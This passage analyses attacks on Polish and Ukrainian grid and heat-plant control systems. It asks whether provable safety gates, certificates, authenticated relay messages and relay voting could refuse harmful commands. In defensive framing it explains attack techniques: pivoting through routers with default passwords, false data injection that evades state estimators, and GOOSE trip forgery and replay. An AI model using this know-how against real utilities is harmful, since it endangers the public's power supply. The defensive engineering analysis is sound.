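In August 2026, CERT Polska described another attack from the same day. At about seven in the morning, a steam turbine and the water treatment system stopped at a smaller heat and power plant that serves some 50,000 residents. Maintenance was under way, so the plant's managers assumed a contractor's engineers had made a mistake, and they reported the event only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because of the other incidents and spent more than three months working out what had happened.

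The intruders had started from one of the wind farms, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. From the farm's firewall they reached a cellular router, and through it a private mobile network that the local grid operator used to communicate with remote sites. On that network they found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password. The controller was connected to the plant's control systems, which they explored for about a week before they acted.

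The grid operator had required the farm's RTU to communicate over a serial link to limit what an intruder at the farm could send, and the farm complied. But no rule covered the router's administration page, which the intruders could reach from the farm's compromised network. The mobile network also let any connected device contact any other, a configuration that CERT Polska found to be common in Poland.

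The plant's staff said the intruders switched Siemens controllers at the plant to "stop" mode and set a password that prevented anyone from restarting or reprogramming them. Recovery began at about 7:30, while the intruders were still in the network. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded the control programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The backups spared the plant a longer outage, but the resets erased the controllers' logs.

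A gate could have checked the stop instruction, unlike the deletion of a file. A signature check at the controllers would have refused it if the intruders couldn't have used the signing key. Checking its consequences is harder because stopping a turbine is often the safe action, so a specification written only to prevent physical damage might have allowed it. To refuse it, the gate would have needed a rule about maintaining the supply of heat and power, and a way to distinguish an attack from a maintenance stop on a day when contractors were on site.

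### Who attacked Poland?

Analysts agreed that the attackers were linked to the Russian state but disagreed about which agency. ESET and Dragos pointed with moderate confidence to Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, according to The Hacker News' *CERT Polska Details Coordinated Cyber Attacks on 30+ Wind and Solar Farms* (2026). CERT Polska attributed the attack to a different group, known as Static Tundra and Berserk Bear among other names, which is linked to the Federal Security Service (FSB).

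ESET relied on the malware's resemblance to earlier Sandworm tools. CERT Polska also saw similarities but thought them too general to settle the matter, and gave more weight to the compromised servers and routers from which the intruders had connected. The conclusions may be partly compatible. ESET allowed that other groups might have carried out other parts of the operation, as the Ukrainian news site Європейська правда reported in *У Польщі вважають, що хакери розвідки РФ причетні до кібератак на енергооб’єкти* (2026). CERT Polska couldn't determine whether Sandworm had taken part.

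In July 2026 Britain and the European Union formally blamed the FSB's Centre 16. The EU accused it of sabotaging "combined heating and power plants" in Poland, in the EEAS's *Statement by the High Representative on behalf of the European Union*. In its follow-up a few weeks later, CERT Polska did not attribute the attack on the smaller plant, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. The Kremlin has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations.

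### Which check would have refused which action?

Many of the actions in Poland, and several in Ukraine, disabled devices without sending the grid a command that a gate could check. A gate can block a command to open a breaker, but it can't make a disabled RTU report measurements or a disabled relay detect a fault. Intruders could also disable the gate itself, which would lock out the dispatchers if the gate blocked every command when it failed.

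Designers could extend the idea to administrative actions, so that a device would delete its system files or reset itself only with a signed request. The rule would have to be enforced by hardware that someone with full administrator rights could not override. This could have stopped much of the damage in Poland, but it is access control rather than a proof about the grid.

The table assumes that the signature check covers commands and new firmware but not administrative logins, and that the firmware gate is separate hardware that accepts only signed files. As far as the incident reports show, none of these checks was active on the attacked devices.

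| Action | Signature check | Gate at the breaker | Gate on firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine 2015: breakers opened from dispatchers' workstations | No, the signature would be valid | Only if the specification limits the loss of customers' supply | No |
| Ukraine 2015: converters' firmware overwritten | Yes, unless the maker's key was stolen | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| Ukraine 2016: malware commands sent straight to RTUs | Probably, unless the malware could use the control centre's key | Only if the specification limits the loss of customers' supply | No |
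| Ukraine 2016: attempt to disable relays through a software flaw | Uncertain, since the flaw might act before the check | No | No, unless it also demanded proof that the relay keeps running |
| Poland 2025: corrupted firmware on Hitachi RTUs | Yes in principle, but a known flaw could have defeated it | No | Yes |
| Poland 2025: files deleted from RTUs and relays | No | No | No |
| Poland 2025: serial device servers reset and readdressed | No | No | No |
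| Poland 2025: turbine controllers stopped | Yes, if the intruders couldn't use the key | No, but a similar gate at the controller might, if its specification protected supply | No |

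## What would have to be proved about a command?

Whether a gate would have blocked the breaker commands in Ukraine would have depended mainly on its specification. A specification for switching can include local interlocks, limits on the state the grid settles into after the command, and limits on what happens while it settles. Checking an interlock requires the positions of a few switches and perhaps a voltage reading. Checking the settled state requires measurements from the whole network, and checking the transition also requires a model of how the generators respond.

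### Interlocks

Before a crew works on a line, someone earths it by connecting its conductors to the ground, so that they can't give anyone a shock. Earthing a live line causes a short circuit. An interlock can prevent this with a rule such as:

close the earthing switch only if (isolator open) and (line voltage = 0).

The isolator is the switch that separates the line from the substation. The rule includes the voltage because the substation at the other end may still be feeding the line.

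A team can prove that a set of interlocks works before installing it. A substation with 20 switches has about a million combinations of switch positions, so a program can check all of them to confirm that no permitted command leads from a safe combination to a forbidden one. After that, the device only has to evaluate a short logical formula for each command, which takes microseconds. But the proof covers only one substation. If a command at the other end of a line energises it while it is earthed at this end, it still causes a short circuit, so the interlock at the other end needs to receive the position of this earthing switch.

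An exhaustive search works because switches have a finite number of positions. But according to *Hybrid dynamical systems modeling of power systems* (2025), formal methods developed for discrete operations don't apply directly to a grid, where switching also changes continuous quantities such as power and frequency.

### Line flows once the grid has settled

Engineers call the simplest calculation of line flows "DC power flow", although it describes an alternating-current grid. It ignores losses and treats all voltages as equal in size. What remains is the angle θ of the voltage at each bus, a point where lines, generators or customers connect. The power flowing from bus i to bus j is

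fᵢⱼ = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / xᵢⱼ,

where xᵢⱼ is the line's reactance. At every bus, the power leaving over the lines has to equal what generators put in minus what customers take out.

Suppose three identical lines connect buses 1, 2 and 3 in a triangle, and each can carry 80 megawatts (MW). A plant at bus 1 supplies 90 MW to customers at bus 3. The direct line and the route through bus 2 have the same difference in voltage angle between their ends, but the route through bus 2 has twice the reactance, so it carries 30 MW and the direct line carries 60 MW. If a dispatcher opens the direct line, all 90 MW flows through bus 2 and overloads both remaining lines.

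The table shows what a gate would decide if its specification covered line limits and customers' supply, with and without the N-1 rule.

| Demand at bus 3 | Lines opened | Flows afterwards | Limits and supply only | With the N-1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 MW | 1–3 | 90 MW on 1–2 and 2–3 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 75 MW | 1–3 | 75 MW on 1–2 and 2–3 | Allow | Refuse, since losing either line would cut off bus 3 |
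| 75 MW | 1–2 | 75 MW on 1–3 | Allow | Refuse, since losing 1–3 would cut off bus 3 |
| 75 MW | 1–3 and 1–2 | None, and bus 3 has no supply | Refuse | Refuse |

At 90 MW the grid breaks the N-1 rule before any command is issued, because a fault on the direct line would overload the others. At 75 MW it satisfies the rule as long as all three lines are in service. A strict N-1 rule would forbid taking any of these lines out for maintenance, however low the demand, because customers at bus 3 would then depend on a route with no backup. Real transmission grids have more routes, but some places have only two lines, and the specification would have to define when operators may accept the risk there.

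### Short certificates for line flows

For this kind of check, the certificate can be a list of the angles at each bus after the command. With line 1–3 open, 75 MW of demand and a reactance of one unit per line, the angles are 150, 75 and 0 in matching units. The checker subtracts the angles at the two ends of each closed line and gets a flow of 75 MW, which is below the 80 MW limit. It also confirms that power balances at each bus. On a connected grid, the linear equations have only one solution, apart from adding the same constant to every angle, so any list that balances gives the right flows.

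The N-1 rule requires one such list for each element the grid might lose. A grid with 10,000 lines would need about 10,000 lists and 100 million flow calculations, which an ordinary computer could do in about a second. If the grid also had 10,000 buses and each angle took 8 bytes, the lists would fill about 800 megabytes, which is a lot to send to a substation for one command. A checker in the control centre could read the lists and send the breaker a short signed result, but the gate at the breaker would then depend on the control centre's hardware.

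Demand also changes between the measurement and the command, so the certificate should cover a range of demand. Suppose customers at bus 2 use at most 3 MW and customers at bus 3 use at most 75 MW. With line 1–3 open, line 1–2 carries the sum of the two demands. The certificate can then be an instruction to add the two limits, which gives 78 MW. In a larger network, the certificate is a list of weights, and the checker multiplies each limit by its weight and adds the results. Under the linear model, the theory of linear programming guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever the line stays within its rating across the whole range, so a prover with enough time can find a certificate for any safe command.

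### Two safe commands that are unsafe together

Now suppose two dispatchers act at the same moment, with demand at 75 MW. One asks to open line 1–3 and the other line 1–2. Two gates without the N-1 rule each check one command against the same snapshot of the grid, in which all three lines are in service. Each gate receives a correct proof that its command is safe if nothing else changes, so both commands are approved and bus 3 loses its supply.

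One remedy is to number the states of the grid. The number goes up whenever a switch moves, and every certificate includes the number of the state it describes. Once line 1–3 has opened, the certificate for opening line 1–2 is out of date and the prover has to try again. This works only if the second gate is notified of the change before it acts, so a coordinator has to let commands through one at a time. A gate that has lost contact with the coordinator must either refuse every command or risk accepting a certificate for an outdated state.

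The coordinator could instead issue reservations, treating each command as already carried out from the moment of approval. Reservations need an expiry time, or an approved but forgotten command could block others indefinitely. An intruder might also request reservations just to obstruct the dispatchers. Relays trip without the coordinator's approval, and a trip can change the grid between a command's approval and its execution, so the coordinator has to cancel any approval that the trip affects.

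The N-1 rule provides some protection without coordination. If each of two commands takes one element out of service and each passes an N-1 check, the pair is safe, because the check on one command already covered the loss of the other element. In the three-bus example, gates with the N-1 rule would have refused both commands. The rule doesn't cover three simultaneous commands, though, and even two commands may use up the margin the grid needs for its next fault.

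Engineers can sometimes design the gates so that they hardly need to communicate. *Distributed Barrier Certificates for Safe Operation of Inverter-Based Microgrids* (2019) gives conditions that each device can check on its own state, and if every device meets its condition, the whole microgrid stays safe. Engineers have to design the conditions together, allowing for how neighbouring devices affect each other. They would have to redesign the conditions when the network changed, so this approach suits adjusting inverters better than opening lines.

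### Voltages and the full power flow equations

DC power flow says nothing about whether voltages stay within limits, and it becomes less accurate on large, heavily loaded grids. AC power flow includes the voltages and also reactive power, which moves back and forth each cycle and helps to support the voltage. Its equations are nonlinear. Even with no losses and fixed voltage sizes, the line equation becomes

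sin(θᵢ − θⱼ) = xᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ.

Finding an acceptable solution can be very difficult. *AC-Feasibility on Tree Networks is NP-Hard* (Lehmann, Grastien and Van Hentenryck, 2014) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any combination of generator outputs can meet a given demand. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves all cases of such a problem in reasonable time. The proof starts with the puzzle of deciding whether some of a set of whole numbers add up to an exact total, and turns it into a grid. Each number becomes a generator connected to one central customer, who needs real and reactive power in a ratio that a line can deliver only when it is carrying nothing or is at its limit. Every generator must therefore be fully on or fully off, so finding a combination that supplies the customer also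 solves the puzzle.

That network has no loops. For networks with loops, Bienstock and Verma (2015) proved a stronger result in *Strong NP-hardness of AC power flows feasibility*, which holds even when the numbers describing the grid are of modest size. They designed a five-bus network that can carry less than about 0.16 units of power or between about 0.77 and 0.89, but no amount between those ranges. It acts like a two-position switch, and they encoded a hard logic puzzle by connecting many copies.

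These results are a limited problem for a gate because they concern the difficulty of finding a solution, which the prover does. Once the prover proposes angles and flows, a checker can put them into the equations. The networks constructed for these results are also unlike anything a utility would build, and control centres already solve the AC equations routinely. The difficulty would matter most if the specification required operators to be able to bring the grid back within limits after a loss, because the prover would then have to find a workable set of generator outputs for every possible loss. If it failed to find one in time, the gate would refuse a command that might have been safe.

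Another obstacle is that a certificate probably can't list the exact solution in digits. Bienstock and Verma point out that the solution probably contains irrational numbers, which no finite list of digits can express. They conjecture that solutions within a small error ε can be checked efficiently. A certificate could contain rounded values and a calculation showing that an exact solution lies close to them.

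The AC equations can have several solutions for the same demand, so finding an acceptable state, even by solving them exactly, doesn't prove that the grid will end up there.

### Stability during the change

Opening a line makes the generators' angles overshoot and swing back, and a generator that swings too far falls out of step with the others. Engineers can rule this out with a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that never increases as the grid moves. A ball with too little energy to reach the rim of a bowl will stay inside, and we can know this without calculating its path.

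For one generator connected to a strong grid, the function is

V = ½Mω² − P(δ − δ*) − K(cos δ − cos δ*).

Here δ is the angle by which the generator leads the grid, δ* the angle at which it would settle, ω how fast δ is changing, M the generator's inertia, P the power it produces, and K the most power its lines can transfer. The "rim" is at δ = 180° − δ*. Beyond it, the electrical forces no longer pull the generator back.

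Suppose a generator produces 0.5 units and its lines can transfer at most 1 unit, so it sits 30 degrees ahead of the grid. One command would reduce the maximum transfer to 0.7, and another would reduce it to 0.55. Both limits are above 0.5, so the generator has a state where it could settle in either case, and a check of only that state could approve both commands. At 0.7, V starts at 0.02, below the rim at 0.20, so the generator stays in step. At 0.55, V starts at 0.06, above the rim at 0.03, so the certificate fails, and the generator will slip out of step unless something damps the swing strongly.

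For a grid with many generators, the certificate can be a matrix that defines V. The check in *Towards Electronics-based Emergency Control in Power Grids with High Renewable Penetration* (2015) confirms that the matrix satisfies an inequality that keeps V from growing, and that V starts below its lowest value on the part of the boundary where the grid could escape.

A grid can also stay synchronized but briefly go outside its voltage or frequency limits, which may set off protective relays. One way to prove that this won't happen is to find a barrier certificate, a function that is positive where the grid starts, negative in every forbidden state, and unable to cross zero as the grid's state changes. *Review on Set-Theoretic Methods for Safety Verification and Control of Power System* (2020) describes using barrier certificates to verify that voltage stays within limits while generation and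 consumption vary. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (Han, Xu and Zhang, 2025) attributes the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal directly to voltage instability and reports that the blackout affected around 60 million people for nearly 10 hours.

Both kinds of certificate can fail for a safe command. Mishra, Thorp and Centeno (2017), in *Estimating Relevant Portion of Stability Region using Lyapunov Approach*, explain that the chosen type of function restricts the shape of the region it can certify, so some stable states fall outside. *Lyapunov Functions Family Approach to Transient Stability Assessment* (2014) reduces this problem with a family of functions and an algorithm that searches for one covering the state in question.

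### How large a grid can these proofs cover?

The answer depends on how much of the real grid the model includes. In 2005, Tada, Takazawa and colleagues applied an energy-function method to data for a system with 12,000 buses and 1,300 generators (*Transient Stability Evaluation of a 12,000-bus Power System Data Using TEPCO-BCU*). They examined 199 possible disturbances, which took an average of about 18 seconds each on a computer of the time. The program classed 184 as stable, and detailed simulations confirmed all of them. It flagged the other 15 as possibly unstable, but 13 of those were stable, so a gate using this program would have refused about 7% of the safe cases.

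That result is encouraging for a screening tool, but it isn't a proof about the detailed model, because the program simplified the equipment that controls the generators' voltage. Tada and colleagues write that the relation between the simplified and detailed models "cannot be proved mathematically", although their simulations supported it. They also estimate that dynamic checks take roughly a thousand times as much computing as checks of settled states.

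Proofs that include more of the physics have covered far smaller grids. In *Power System CBFs*, Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) used reachability analysis, which calculates a region guaranteed to contain every state the grid could enter. They proved that every generator's frequency in a standard test system with 39 buses and 10 generators would stay within 0.5 hertz of normal for 2.5 seconds while demand rose by about 2%. The calculation took about eight minutes. They report that earlier work of this kind had reached 30 buses, and that a preliminary attempt with 140 didn't finish in a practical time.

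The proof covers a mild disturbance in which no breaker opens. It leaves out the hard limits built into generator controls, and Albustami and colleagues list protection logic as future work. Those omissions matter for a switching command, because a relay that trips halfway through a swing changes the equations.

Speed may be the easier part to improve. *Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation* (2026) reports guaranteed regions covering several seconds on the 39-bus system, computed in about 0.1 seconds. Much of this speed probably comes from using a simpler model, since a Jordan transformation applies to linear equations. Eight minutes would be fine for planned maintenance, if the grid was still within the range covered by the proof when the crew was ready.

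Another way to handle larger systems is to divide them up. The usual algorithms for constructing Lyapunov functions work only on systems with a few variables, so *Stability and Control of Power Systems using Vector Lyapunov Functions* (2015) finds one function for each part of the grid and proves that the parts remain stable when connected.

Machine learning can also find candidate functions. But according to Han and colleagues, a learned Lyapunov function becomes invalid if the network's layout changes at all, as it does when a line is opened. Their own method reuses the same small neural networks across different grid layouts. They allow the results to be tested by sampling, which may find a counterexample but can't prove that none exists. Sampling can prove a result only if there is a known limit on how much the function can change between sampled points. *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning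 Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026) uses such limits for railway power networks that are too large for an exhaustive solver.

*Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) verifies a neural network's predictions for a 500-bus model of South Carolina and leaves fewer than 0.5% of the sampled cases undecided. The guarantee covers the network's output, not the grid itself.

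Albustami and colleagues also built a filter that adjusts a command when it can't be safely carried out as given. In one simulation of a severe rise in demand, the grid collapsed after 2.61 seconds without the filter. With the filter it did not collapse, though its voltage still went outside the permitted range. Such a filter suits dispatch commands and voltage settings, which are numbers that can be raised or lowered, but not a command to open a breaker, which has no value to adjust.

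### Valid proofs from false measurements

All of these checks start from an estimate of the grid's present state. As Kundur, in *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid*, lays out the process, software first works out which breakers are closed, then estimates the state from the meters, and then tests what would happen if an element failed. In the linear model, the relation between the readings and the state is

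z = Hx + e,

where z is the list of readings, x the unknown angles, e the measurement errors, and H a matrix that depends on the lines in service. There are usually more readings than unknowns. The estimator picks the state x̂ that fits them best, and the software raises an alarm if the misfit ‖z − Hx̂‖ is larger than a threshold. This catches a broken meter because its reading contradicts the others.

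It doesn't catch an intruder who makes the false readings agree with each other. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that if someone adds Hc to the readings, for any list of angle errors c, the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c and the misfit doesn't change:

‖(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖.

If an intruder in the three-bus grid carrying 90 MW changes only the reading for the direct line, from 60 to 50 MW, the readings no longer add up and the alarm sounds. But if the intruder changes all the readings together, to 50 MW on the direct line, 25 MW on the other route and 75 MW of demand, the readings describe a possible state and the estimator accepts them. The prover then correctly proves that a grid carrying 75 MW can operate without line 1–3. The gate opens the line, and the actual 90 MW flows through lines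 rated for 80 MW.

In simulations of a 300-bus system with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trying to insert a specific error into one angle usually had to control only 10 meters. In the longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) are more cautious about the practical danger. The attacker has to know which lines are currently in service, but this changes often and normally only control centres know it. Many of the meters are in protected substations, and an experienced operator might notice that something is wrong. These obstacles would be lower for intruders like those of 2015, who spent months inside the Ukrainian companies' networks.

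The demonstration also used the linear model. Estimators based on the AC equations make the attack harder to calculate, but they don't rule it out. *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2021) cites later work on attacks against AC estimation and against the failure analysis that an N-1 check relies on.

### Defences against false measurements

The most direct defence is to protect enough meters to determine the state on their own. On the three-bus grid, trustworthy readings from lines 1–2 and 2–3 would be enough, because they fix both differences in angle. Any false state would have to change at least one of those readings. In general, the rows of H for the protected meters must have full column rank, which means that any change in the state changes at least one of their readings. A 300-bus grid has 299 unknown angles, so it would need at least 299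 protected meters, about a quarter of the 1,122 in the simulations. In practice it would need more, because if it had only 299 and one failed, some false states would leave all the remaining protected readings unchanged.

Each protected meter would sign its readings together with the time, so an intruder couldn't alter them or replay old ones. Breaker positions need the same protection because H depends on them. Signatures don't help if someone tampers with the sensor or its wiring before the meter signs the reading.

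A gate at the breaker can also compare the certificate with its own measurements. In the false-data example, the certificate lists 50 MW on the direct line but the local instrument measures 60 MW, so the gate rejects the command. The intruder could leave that reading alone and falsify the others. That wouldn't work on this small grid, because in every consistent state with 60 MW on the direct line, opening that line would overload at least one other. On a large grid, false readings could hide an overload far from the breaker. Still, the local comparison takes little extra work, since relays already measure current and voltage, and it forces an intruder to compromise the substation as well as the control centre.

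When few protected readings are available, the prover can show that the command is safe for every possible value of the missing quantities. This fits the requirement in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model handle uncertainty to which nobody can assign probabilities. However, the gate would refuse commands more often. If trusted readings showed only that demand at bus 3 was between 60 and 95 MW, the gate would keep line 1–3 closed even if demand was actually 75 MW, and the maintenance crew would have to wait.

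## Can protective relays be gated?

A relay has to trip its breaker in less time than almost any proof about the network takes. Proofs are much better suited to changes to a relay's settings and software, which are less urgent.

### From fault to cleared fault

Suppose a branch falls across a transmission line whose relay sends its orders over a digital network. With typical modern equipment on a 60-hertz grid, the steps take roughly this long:

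1. The relay measures the current and voltage and recognises the fault: about one cycle, or 17 milliseconds.
2. The trip message reaches the device that operates the breaker: up to 3 milliseconds.
3. The breaker's contacts separate and the arc between them goes out: two or three cycles, or 33 to 50 milliseconds.

The total is about 53 to 70 milliseconds. IEC 61850, the international standard for communication inside substations, sets the limit for the message. *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850* (Herath, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives this limit as 3 milliseconds for the most urgent messages, while *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) gives 4. A gate therefore has at most a few milliseconds.

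The fastest network proof in the previous section took about 100 milliseconds for a simplified model of a 39-bus system. Waiting for it would more than double the time to clear the fault. Checking a large grid against the N-1 rule would take about a second.

That delay matters to nearby generators as well as to the faulted line. A generator running at half its rating, with the inertia assumed in the Aurora example, speeds up by 3 hertz every second when it can't deliver its power. If a fault at its terminals blocks all of that power for t seconds, its angle grows by

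½ × 360 × 3 × t² = 540t² degrees.

The generator gains about 2 degrees on the grid if the breaker clears the fault in 0.06 seconds, and 14 degrees if a proof adds 0.1 seconds. If the proof adds a full second, the generator gets more than one and a half turns ahead and falls out of step long before the gate responds.

The proof would probably also be out of date, since the control room's latest measurements would come from before the fault.

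### Authenticating the trip message

The receiving device has time to check who sent a trip message. The standard messages, called GOOSE (Generic Object-Oriented Substation Event), carry no authentication, so any device on the same part of the substation's network can forge one. IEC 62351, a companion security standard, adds authentication.

The 2007 edition of the relevant part of the standard recommended digital signatures. *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (2026) reports that checking an RSA signature takes several milliseconds, which is too slow for a trip. The 2020 edition therefore recommends message authentication codes. The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses it to compute a short code from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ. This is much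 faster, but any device that holds the key can produce a valid code, so an intruder who takes over a relay can still send authenticated trip orders.

Herath and colleagues timed such a check at the receiving end, using an ordinary computer with a modest processor in place of a relay. It took 0.38 milliseconds on average and 0.64 at most. They estimate that the work at both ends adds less than 2 milliseconds in total. A real relay's processor could be slower, or faster if its maker optimised the code, so the result suggests that the check is feasible but doesn't establish this for any particular model.

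They also attacked the system in several ways. The code exposed altered messages, but it didn't stop a replay, in which the attacker records a genuine trip message and sends it again later. A rule about the order of message numbers caught the replay, and the two checks together took at most 0.88 milliseconds. Neither check helped when the attacker made a network switch drop the trip message.

The rule had a worse problem when Herath and colleagues used it alone and flooded the network with false messages. It lost track of the numbering and began to discard genuine messages too. In a real substation, this failure could block the trip that the security check was supposed to protect.

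Some designers omit authentication. *An Adaptive Overcurrent Protection for Solar-based DC Microgrids Using IEC 61850* (2023) leaves security off because it raises the transfer time from 0.066 milliseconds to as much as 1.8. A relay could instead compute authentication codes for likely future messages and store them, as *Caching-based Multicast Message Authentication in Time-critical Industrial Control Systems* (2023) proposes. This works because a trip message has few possible contents, but a large grid has far too many possible states to store a proof for each.

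### Missed trips and false trips

If a gate blocks a genuine trip, the equipment may be beyond repair by the time a backup relay acts. Bommareddy, Qian and colleagues, in *Real-Time Byzantine Resilience for Power Grid Substations*, give the example of a high-voltage transformer, which costs millions of dollars and takes more than a year to obtain.

A gate that approves every trip isn't safe either, because an unnecessary trip pushes power onto other lines. On 14 August 2003, a cascade cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern and midwestern United States and Ontario. Several lines in northern Ohio had already sagged into trees and gone out of service. Then a major 345-kilovolt line, Sammis–Star, tripped although it had no fault.

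The relay responsible was a distance relay. PNNL, a US national laboratory, describes these as protecting transmission lines of about 10 to 300 miles. The relay divides voltage by current to get an impedance. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low impedance suggests a fault, and the closer the fault, the lower the impedance. That afternoon, low voltage and very heavy load on the line brought the impedance into the range that the relay treated as a distant fault, and it tripped the line as its settings required. Other relays then tripped lines in Ohio and Michigan in much the same way, and the cascade spread.

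If a gate had required a proof that the grid could safely lose Sammis–Star, it would have blocked that trip. This might have given operators time to disconnect some customers, but the overloaded line might also have sagged into a tree. It would have been better to intervene years earlier, when engineers chose the relay's setting.

Relays still make the wrong decision fairly often. The usual measure is the misoperation rate, which ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines as misoperations as a percentage of all protection system operations. The rate in the western grid was 4.3% in the last quarter of 2025, or 53 misoperations against 1,223 operations, according to WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*. The rate in the Midwest Reliability Organization's region was nearly 6% in 2024, the lowest in six years, according to Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk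 Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*. NERC (2026) planned to publish its first annual engineering analysis of misoperations by the end of 2026.

Most of these errors are probably false trips. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* describes unnecessary trips as by far the largest category in NERC's data. Their number is weak evidence for a gate that makes tripping harder, because one missed trip can do more damage than many false ones.

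### Making relays vote

Utilities already trade false trips against missed faults when they decide how many relays must agree. Suppose each relay has a 1% chance of tripping falsely in some situation and a 1% chance of missing a real fault, and that errors are independent across relays.

| Arrangement | False trip | Missed trip |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1% |
| Two relays, either can trip | 2% | 0.01% |
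| Two relays, both must agree | 0.01% | 2% |
| Four relays, any two must agree | 0.06% | 0.0004% |

A gate between a relay and its breaker is like a pair of relays that must both agree before the breaker trips. It reduces false trips, but each time it wrongly refuses a command, the result is a missed trip. The four-relay arrangement produces fewer false trips and fewer missed trips than a single relay, but the figures are far too optimistic if all four relays have the same bad setting.

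Bommareddy and colleagues built a system of this type to tolerate an intruder controlling one relay while another is restarting. They proved that, under those conditions, the breaker trips only if at least one honest relay requests it, and that it does trip when the grid needs it to. The proof concerns the voting rules, so engineers can complete it before installation and no further proof is needed during a fault. It assumes that honest relays always detect dangerous faults and that nobody has falsified the measurements.

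Two versions were tested on small desktop computers that emulated the relays. The breaker had to change state within a quarter of a cycle (4.167 milliseconds) of the measurement. Each test covered a million actions.

In the faster version, each relay sends a signed order to a device at the breaker, which counts the votes. With no faults, this took 0.8 milliseconds on average, and the slowest action in any test took 2.9 milliseconds. This is fast for public-key signatures, and it suggests that they were slow in older studies partly because of the hardware and methods used.

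The other version combines the relays' votes into one signature, so the breaker's device can be simpler and harder to attack. It averaged about 2 milliseconds. In the two hardest tests, with only two working relays left, it missed the limit four times in one and twice in the other. The main objection is cost, since Bommareddy and colleagues put the price of a relay at tens of thousands of dollars.

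### What can wait for a proof

A relay receives several kinds of instruction that are less urgent than a trip, and an intruder could misuse any of them.

Changes to a relay's settings and logic (the programmed conditions that combine its measurements with signals from other devices) are the best candidates for gating, because engineers normally plan them in advance. New firmware needs at least a signature check, and the 2016 attempt to disable relays in Ukraine is a reason to also require a proof that the software never stops running.

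Turning off a protection function also deserves a check, since the Aurora test team did this, according to Zeller's account. Crews sometimes need to disable a relay to test it. An interlock could allow this only while a second relay protects the same line, and a short local rule would be enough to enforce that condition.

Remote orders to open or close the breaker can usually wait for the gate to check them too. The relay's own trips would bypass the gate. But an intruder who could rewrite the relay's logic could make an ordinary opening look like a trip, so the bypass is safe only if the gate also protects the relay's logic and settings.

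### A relay that accepts only certified settings

Here is how a utility could require a proof for new settings:

1. Engineers write down the faults the relay must handle, the range of grid conditions in which they may occur, and what the relay must do in each case.
2. A prover in the engineering office, which can run overnight, looks for a proof that the proposed settings meet these requirements.
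3. The office sends the settings to the relay with a certificate, which names the exact settings, the relay, its firmware version and the grid conditions covered.
4. Trusted hardware in the relay checks the certificate while the old settings stay in force.
5. If the certificate is valid, the relay switches to the new settings in one step. Otherwise it keeps the old ones and raises an alarm.
6. The relay trips as usual, without asking for further permission.

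A distance relay might protect a 345-kilovolt line with an impedance of 30 ohms, followed by another line of 25 ohms. In zone 1, the relay trips at once if it measures less than 24 ohms. In zone 2, it trips after 0.4 seconds below 36 ohms, and in zone 3, as a backup for the next line, it trips after one second below 62 ohms. In this example, each of these limits may be wrong by up to 10% in practice.

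The specification also has to cover heavy load. A NERC standard that followed the 2003 blackout gives owners several ways to set limits for this. One is that the relay must not trip at 150% of the line's rated current with the voltage at 85% of normal. If the rating is 2,000 amperes, the impedance the relay measures under that load is

0.85 × (345,000 / √3) / (1.5 × 2,000) ≈ 56.4 ohms.

| Requirement | Calculation | Result |
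|---|---|---|
| Zone 1 must not reach the next line | 1.1 × 24 = 26.4, below 30 | Pass |
| Zone 2 must cover its own line | 0.9 × 36 = 32.4, above 30 | Pass |
| Zone 3 must cover the next line | 0.9 × 62 = 55.8, above 55 | Pass |
| Zone 3 must not trip on heavy load | 1.1 × 62 = 68.2, but must be below 56.4 | Fail |

If the specification listed only faults, the relay would have accepted these settings, including the kind of error that tripped Sammis–Star. With the load requirement, no limit for zone 3 works, because it would have to be at least 61.1 ohms to cover the next line and at most 51.3 to ignore the load. The engineers would have to give up some backup coverage or change the method. (Real relays also use the angle between voltage and current, which helps to distinguish load from faults, so the conflict is often milder than in this example.)

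The relay can check this arithmetic almost instantly. Proving that the requirements hold under all the listed grid conditions is harder. For example, if another line feeds an equal current into the substation between the two lines, the relay measures the next line's impedance as twice its actual value. A fault at the far end of that line then measures 30 + 2 × 25 = 80 ohms, and zone 3 doesn't detect it. The certificate must therefore specify which other lines and generators may be in service.

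Engineers already calculate relay settings from extreme conditions, such as the largest and smallest fault currents. *Fast Searching of Extreme Operating Conditions for Relay Protection Setting Calculation* (2025) proposes using machine learning to find those extremes faster. Like sampling, such a search can find a counterexample but can't prove that none exists, so the prover would still need a mathematical limit on the effects of any permitted condition.

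A relay can also store several groups of settings and switch between them as the grid changes. *A Probabilistic Approach to Adaptive Protection in the Smart Grid* (2023) describes preparing such groups offline. Its method identifies the equipment whose status matters to a given relay, so the relay needs status messages only about that equipment. Each group could have its own certificate. The status messages would need authentication, since a false one could activate a group meant for a different grid state.

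Keeping the old settings is a much safer default than refusing a trip, but they may no longer suit the grid after a utility connects a new line or power plant. An expired certificate should therefore raise an alarm but never switch the relay off. After a storm, crews may also need settings that nobody has certified, so someone on site needs the authority to override the gate.

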